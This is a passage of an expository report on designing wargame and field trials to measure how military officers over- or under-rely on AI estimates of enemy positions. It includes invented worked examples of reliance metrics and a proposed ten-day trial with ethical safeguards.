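Kott and Milks chose simulation because few real operations leave a reliable record of where the enemy was, and live exercises are expensive and hard to control. In simulation, they could play two or three games a day, with 10 to 16 people besides the players to run the games, collect the data and enter the friendly commander's orders. Capstone 6 involved about 9,000 people in the desert, and nobody could repeat the same battle with different software.

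The choice involves a trade-off that Kass describes for military experiments in general in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008). Participants must be able to use the new tool, and organisers must be able to detect a change, trace it to the tool and apply the result to real operations. Kass argues that no single experiment can fully meet all four requirements, because measures that help with one interfere with another. For example, repeating a battle under identical conditions makes a change easier to detect but makes the battle less like war. Willis, Bayer and colleagues, of the Army's Maneuver Battle Lab, similarly write that repeated runs of simulations without people are ideal for finding a change and its cause, but that critics doubt the results apply to combat.

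| | Wargame | Field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Several games a day | Usually one battle, fought once |
| Matched conditions | One commander can fight the same battle with and without the software | Weather, losses and people change between battles |
| Ground truth | The simulator records every position | Trackers and observers, with gaps |
| Reports | Usually complete and on time for friendly forces | Late, garbled or missing |
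| Physical strain | About two hours in a comfortable room | Days of movement, noise and lost sleep |
| Rank and responsibility | A staff assembled for the experiment; mistakes cost points | An officer's own superiors and soldiers; mistakes can injure people |
| Real enemy fire | None | None |

### What the field adds

In the RAID wargames, the commander always had accurate and complete information on his own forces' positions. A company commander in the field may have last heard from a platoon twenty minutes ago. He then has to judge the software's picture of the enemy while unsure where his own troops are, and has less attention left for checking it.

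Fatigue could make officers trust an AI estimate too much or too little. An officer who has been awake for twenty hours may accept an enemy symbol that he would have questioned when rested, or ignore a correct warning because he is too tired to rewrite the plan. RAID games lasted at most two and a half hours, too short to show either effect. A ten-day exercise could show whether officers check the estimate less as the days pass.

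Only a trial with real units can measure how often junior officers reject estimates that their superiors have already accepted. Suppose a battalion commander has accepted the software's estimate that a wood is empty, and a captain thinks it is wrong. In a wargame the captain can object with little risk, but in a real unit he has to go on working with the commander, who may also write his performance report.

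A field commander is also responsible for people who can get hurt. If he sends a platoon up a steep track at night because of a false warning, a vehicle may roll over. That risk gives him a reason to check the warning first that a wargame player, who can only lose points, doesn't have.

The opposing force in a field exercise fires lasers or blanks. An officer who feared for his life might follow every AI warning of an ambush, or trust only what he could see. No ethical trial can test this, so applying field results to war still involves a guess, though a smaller one than applying wargame results.

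### Counting reliance

Organisers of either kind of trial can express overreliance and underreliance as shares, as *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted predictions, does:

- Overreliance = wrong estimates followed ÷ all wrong estimates
- Underreliance = right estimates rejected ÷ all right estimates

In this invented example, an officer receives 100 estimates, of which 80 are right.

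| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right estimates | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong estimates | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All estimates | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The officer agreed with the software 91 per cent of the time. He rejected only 5 per cent of its right estimates (underreliance), but he followed 15 of its 20 wrong ones, an overreliance of 75 per cent. This overreliance is hard to see in the agreement rate because most of the estimates were right. If he had followed every right estimate and rejected every wrong one, he would have agreed with the software 80 per cent of the time.

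The 75 per cent is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 wrong estimates. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. With 100 wrong estimates, the interval would narrow to about 66 to 82 per cent, but at the same error rate the officer would have to judge 500 estimates to see that many wrong ones. Both intervals assume that the estimates are independent, which repeated updates on one false enemy column would not be.

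### Why the officer has to answer first

Overreliance and underreliance don't show whether the software changed the officer's mind, because he may have thought the same before he saw it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before giving them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that depend on that first answer:

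- Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that right advice corrected ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

Assuming every estimate in the example answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an enemy column will reach the bridge by noon, the officer's first judgement was wrong for ten of the 80 right estimates. He accepted six of those ten corrections and refused four, so his relative AI reliance was 60 per cent. His underreliance was only 5 per cent because it is measured against all 80 right estimates, including the 70 that matched his first judgement and so could not have corrected it.

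Two officers could produce the same table of followed and rejected estimates even if the 20 wrong estimates had very different effects in each case.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first judgements among the 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Right judgements kept | 5 | 5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 63% | 25% |
| Right answers to all 100 questions before seeing the software | 78 | 90 |
| Right answers to all 100 questions afterwards | 81 | 81 |

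The software raised Officer A's score by three, because he would have made most of their shared errors anyway. It lowered Officer B's score by nine. An army should probably let A keep the software and either retrain B or take the software away from him, but the army can't tell the two officers apart unless somebody records their first judgements.

How often a person follows advice is also different from how well he picks which advice to follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by picking badly, by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. In a simpler calculation, an officer who followed 91 of the 100 estimates at random would get about 75 right answers. Both officers got 81, so they had some ability to tell good estimates from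 bad. But following every estimate would have given them 80, so their checking gained each of them only one right answer.

The overall share of appropriate responses can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice, because following more advice raises the share when most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

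*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept useful corrections than explanations based on features of the case did, but less likely to keep a correct judgement than if they had seen no explanation. Measuring only how often people accepted useful corrections would have made the examples look like a success.

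### A ten-day trial

This invented design combines methods that researchers or the services already use. Six similar battalions each spend ten days in the field against the same opposing force, five days with the software and five without it. Nobody fires live ammunition. The organisers follow 60 officers, 20 each at company, battalion and brigade level.

#### Recorded first judgements

Six times a day, at moments the officer can't predict, the software delays a new estimate of the enemy by 30 seconds while he says aloud where he thinks the enemy is going and how sure he is. Over the five days with the software, the 60 officers would produce 1,800 records.

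An officer in a fight may not have 30 seconds to answer a trial's questions, and doing so could make his decisions worse. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI. Those who also had to rate the usefulness of each supporting document performed worse and relied on the AI less appropriately, probably because the ratings demanded too much attention. The trial should therefore ask one short question and skip it during an emergency. Since the skipped moments will often be the most stressful, the trial will collect the least data on reliance under the greatest pressure.

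Stating a judgement first could also make officers more careful than usual. To measure that effect, the organisers can skip this step for another group and compare how often each group follows wrong estimates. This measure of overreliance doesn't require a first judgement.

#### Known errors

If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the 1,800 records will include only about 90 wrong estimates, or 30 at each echelon. The organisers can add more, ideally by replaying mistakes the software made in earlier exercises, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. Raising the error rate to 10 per cent would give 60 per echelon, which is about enough to distinguish overreliance of 75 per cent at one echelon from 50 per cent at another, if the errors are independent.

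DoD (2024), the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI, provides some precedent. It calls for test data that developers haven't seen and that can include erroneous inputs, and it requires testers to evaluate the consequences of possible system errors. But the manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, such as a language model that drafts orders.

Misleading soldiers is the most serious ethical problem in this design. A crew that hurries through the dark to meet an imaginary enemy can drive into a ditch. The organisers should alter only enemy symbols and, where a real reserve is close by, forecasts of supplies. They should never alter friendly positions, medical data or safety boundaries. A safety officer at each headquarters should see the true picture and have the power to stop any movement.

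Soldiers under orders can't refuse to take part as freely as civilian volunteers can, so an independent board should approve the plan, and the officers' superiors should never see individual scores. The organisers should tell everyone beforehand that some estimates will be false, and explain afterwards which ones were. This warning will probably make officers more suspicious than usual, so the trial may understate overreliance and overstate underreliance. That loss of accuracy is worth accepting, because soldiers who discovered they had been deceived might distrust the software, and their commanders, in a real war.

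The added errors also make the software less dependable than the version soldiers will get, and people adjust to that. A rate of 10 per cent is a compromise. The organisers could give some battalions software without added errors to measure the effect of the errors.

#### Planned loss of connection

At random times, the organisers cut one headquarters' data links for half an hour. They measure how long its officers take to notice that the enemy symbols have stopped moving, whether anyone acts on an outdated position, and how well the staff estimate without the software. They can also check whether officers follow the software more or less once it returns than they did before. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used a similar design with civilians making eight financial decisions. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the early decisions, and the researchers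 measured how readily people accepted its advice on the last two.

The cut could hide friendly vehicles from one another, but a separate safety radio that always works removes much of that danger. A commander might also object that the cut could waste expensive training time. That objection is weaker, because units need to practise under jamming anyway, as the cavalry squadron did in Ivy Sting 4.

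#### Matched units without the tool

Measuring reliance doesn't require a comparison group, but testing whether the software helps a battalion fight better does. Kass gives the example of a unit that uses its old sensors one day and new ones the next. If it finds more targets on the second day, its operators may just have had more practice. In the ten-day trial, three battalions should therefore start with the software and three without it, and then swap. Swapping also answers the complaint that the comparison units get worse equipment, because every battalion has the software for part of the trial.

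Even with six battalions, a trial could easily miss a small benefit. If the gain from the software varies between battalions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average gain is about 4 points. A brigade staff that has the software may also radio its predictions to a battalion that doesn't. All the battalions under one brigade should therefore have the software at the same time, which further reduces the number of independent comparisons.

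Whoever pays for the software has an interest in the result. A Lawfare article arguing for wargames with control groups warns that, at worst, a sponsor's influence could push a game towards an outcome that justifies the sponsor's programme. An outside body should decide which battalions start with the software, and publish what the trial will measure before it begins.

#### Instrumented positions

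Real positions are hard to establish in the field. Phillips, Hancock and colleagues write in *A Smart Approach for After Action Review Visualization and Analysis* (2022) that ground truth is often unknown in Marine Corps exercises. Nearly 100 people work around the clock to run the largest exercises and prepare the after-action reviews, and they piece events together from what different observers think they saw.

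Trackers would help score estimates, though each kind has gaps. The Marines' instrumented range system reports live positions only where it has radio coverage. Cheap satellite trackers keep recording outside that coverage, but their batteries run down and nobody can read the data until the exercise ends. That delay doesn't matter for scoring, and it keeps the opposing force's positions from leaking to the other side during the battle.

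A tracker can't show what the opposing commander intends, so he would have to record his plans in a sealed log before each move. Researchers could then tell a prediction that was wrong from one that was right until he changed his mind.

#### Logs from every echelon

A field trial also has to record what each officer's screen showed when he made a decision, which sensor and model the estimate came from, and what he ordered. All the clocks have to agree, because a two-minute error could make it look as if an officer ignored a warning he hadn't yet received. With such logs, researchers could follow one false symbol from division to company and see who questioned it. They could also compare how a captain and a colonel handled the same error.

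Such logs record officers' mistakes in detail, and officers may act more cautiously if they think the logs will affect their careers. An enemy who obtained the logs could also learn which false reports the unit tends to believe. The researchers should keep the logs separate from personnel files and publish totals instead of individual decisions.

Human observers add to the cost. In one Marine exercise, Phillips and colleagues collected 959 ratings of how commanders and staffs made decisions, but three commanders were too few to validate the rating scales. Software can log the screens, which leaves observers free to rate a sample of decisions.

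Measurement can also change how units fight. After one Marine exercise, the organisers showed commanders a timeline of how one unit had found and destroyed a mobile command post. In the next exercise, six months later, commanders attacked targets after fewer observations, to save time. That may have been sensible, but it could also lead to more attacks on decoys. Trials that report commanders' speed should also report how often they identified targets correctly.

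### Mixing the two designs

Kass recommends a series of experiments with different strengths instead of one large one. He warns that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new tool wasn't ready. A week of wargames before the field trial, using the same officers and false estimates, would reveal many faults cheaply. It would also measure how often each officer follows wrong estimates before he goes into the field. If a captain follows 50 per cent of them in a conference room and 80 per cent on his fourth night in the field, the difference suggests that field conditions matter, although he may also have got used to the software.

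The organisers could also show simulated enemy units on the real screens of soldiers in the field. DoD encourages testers to combine live and simulated forces to replicate particular scenarios, and Capstone 6 already included many simulated units. A tired division staff in a hot tent would then judge enemy columns whose exact positions the organisers knew. This works less well for a company commander, who can look out of his hatch and see that the road is empty.
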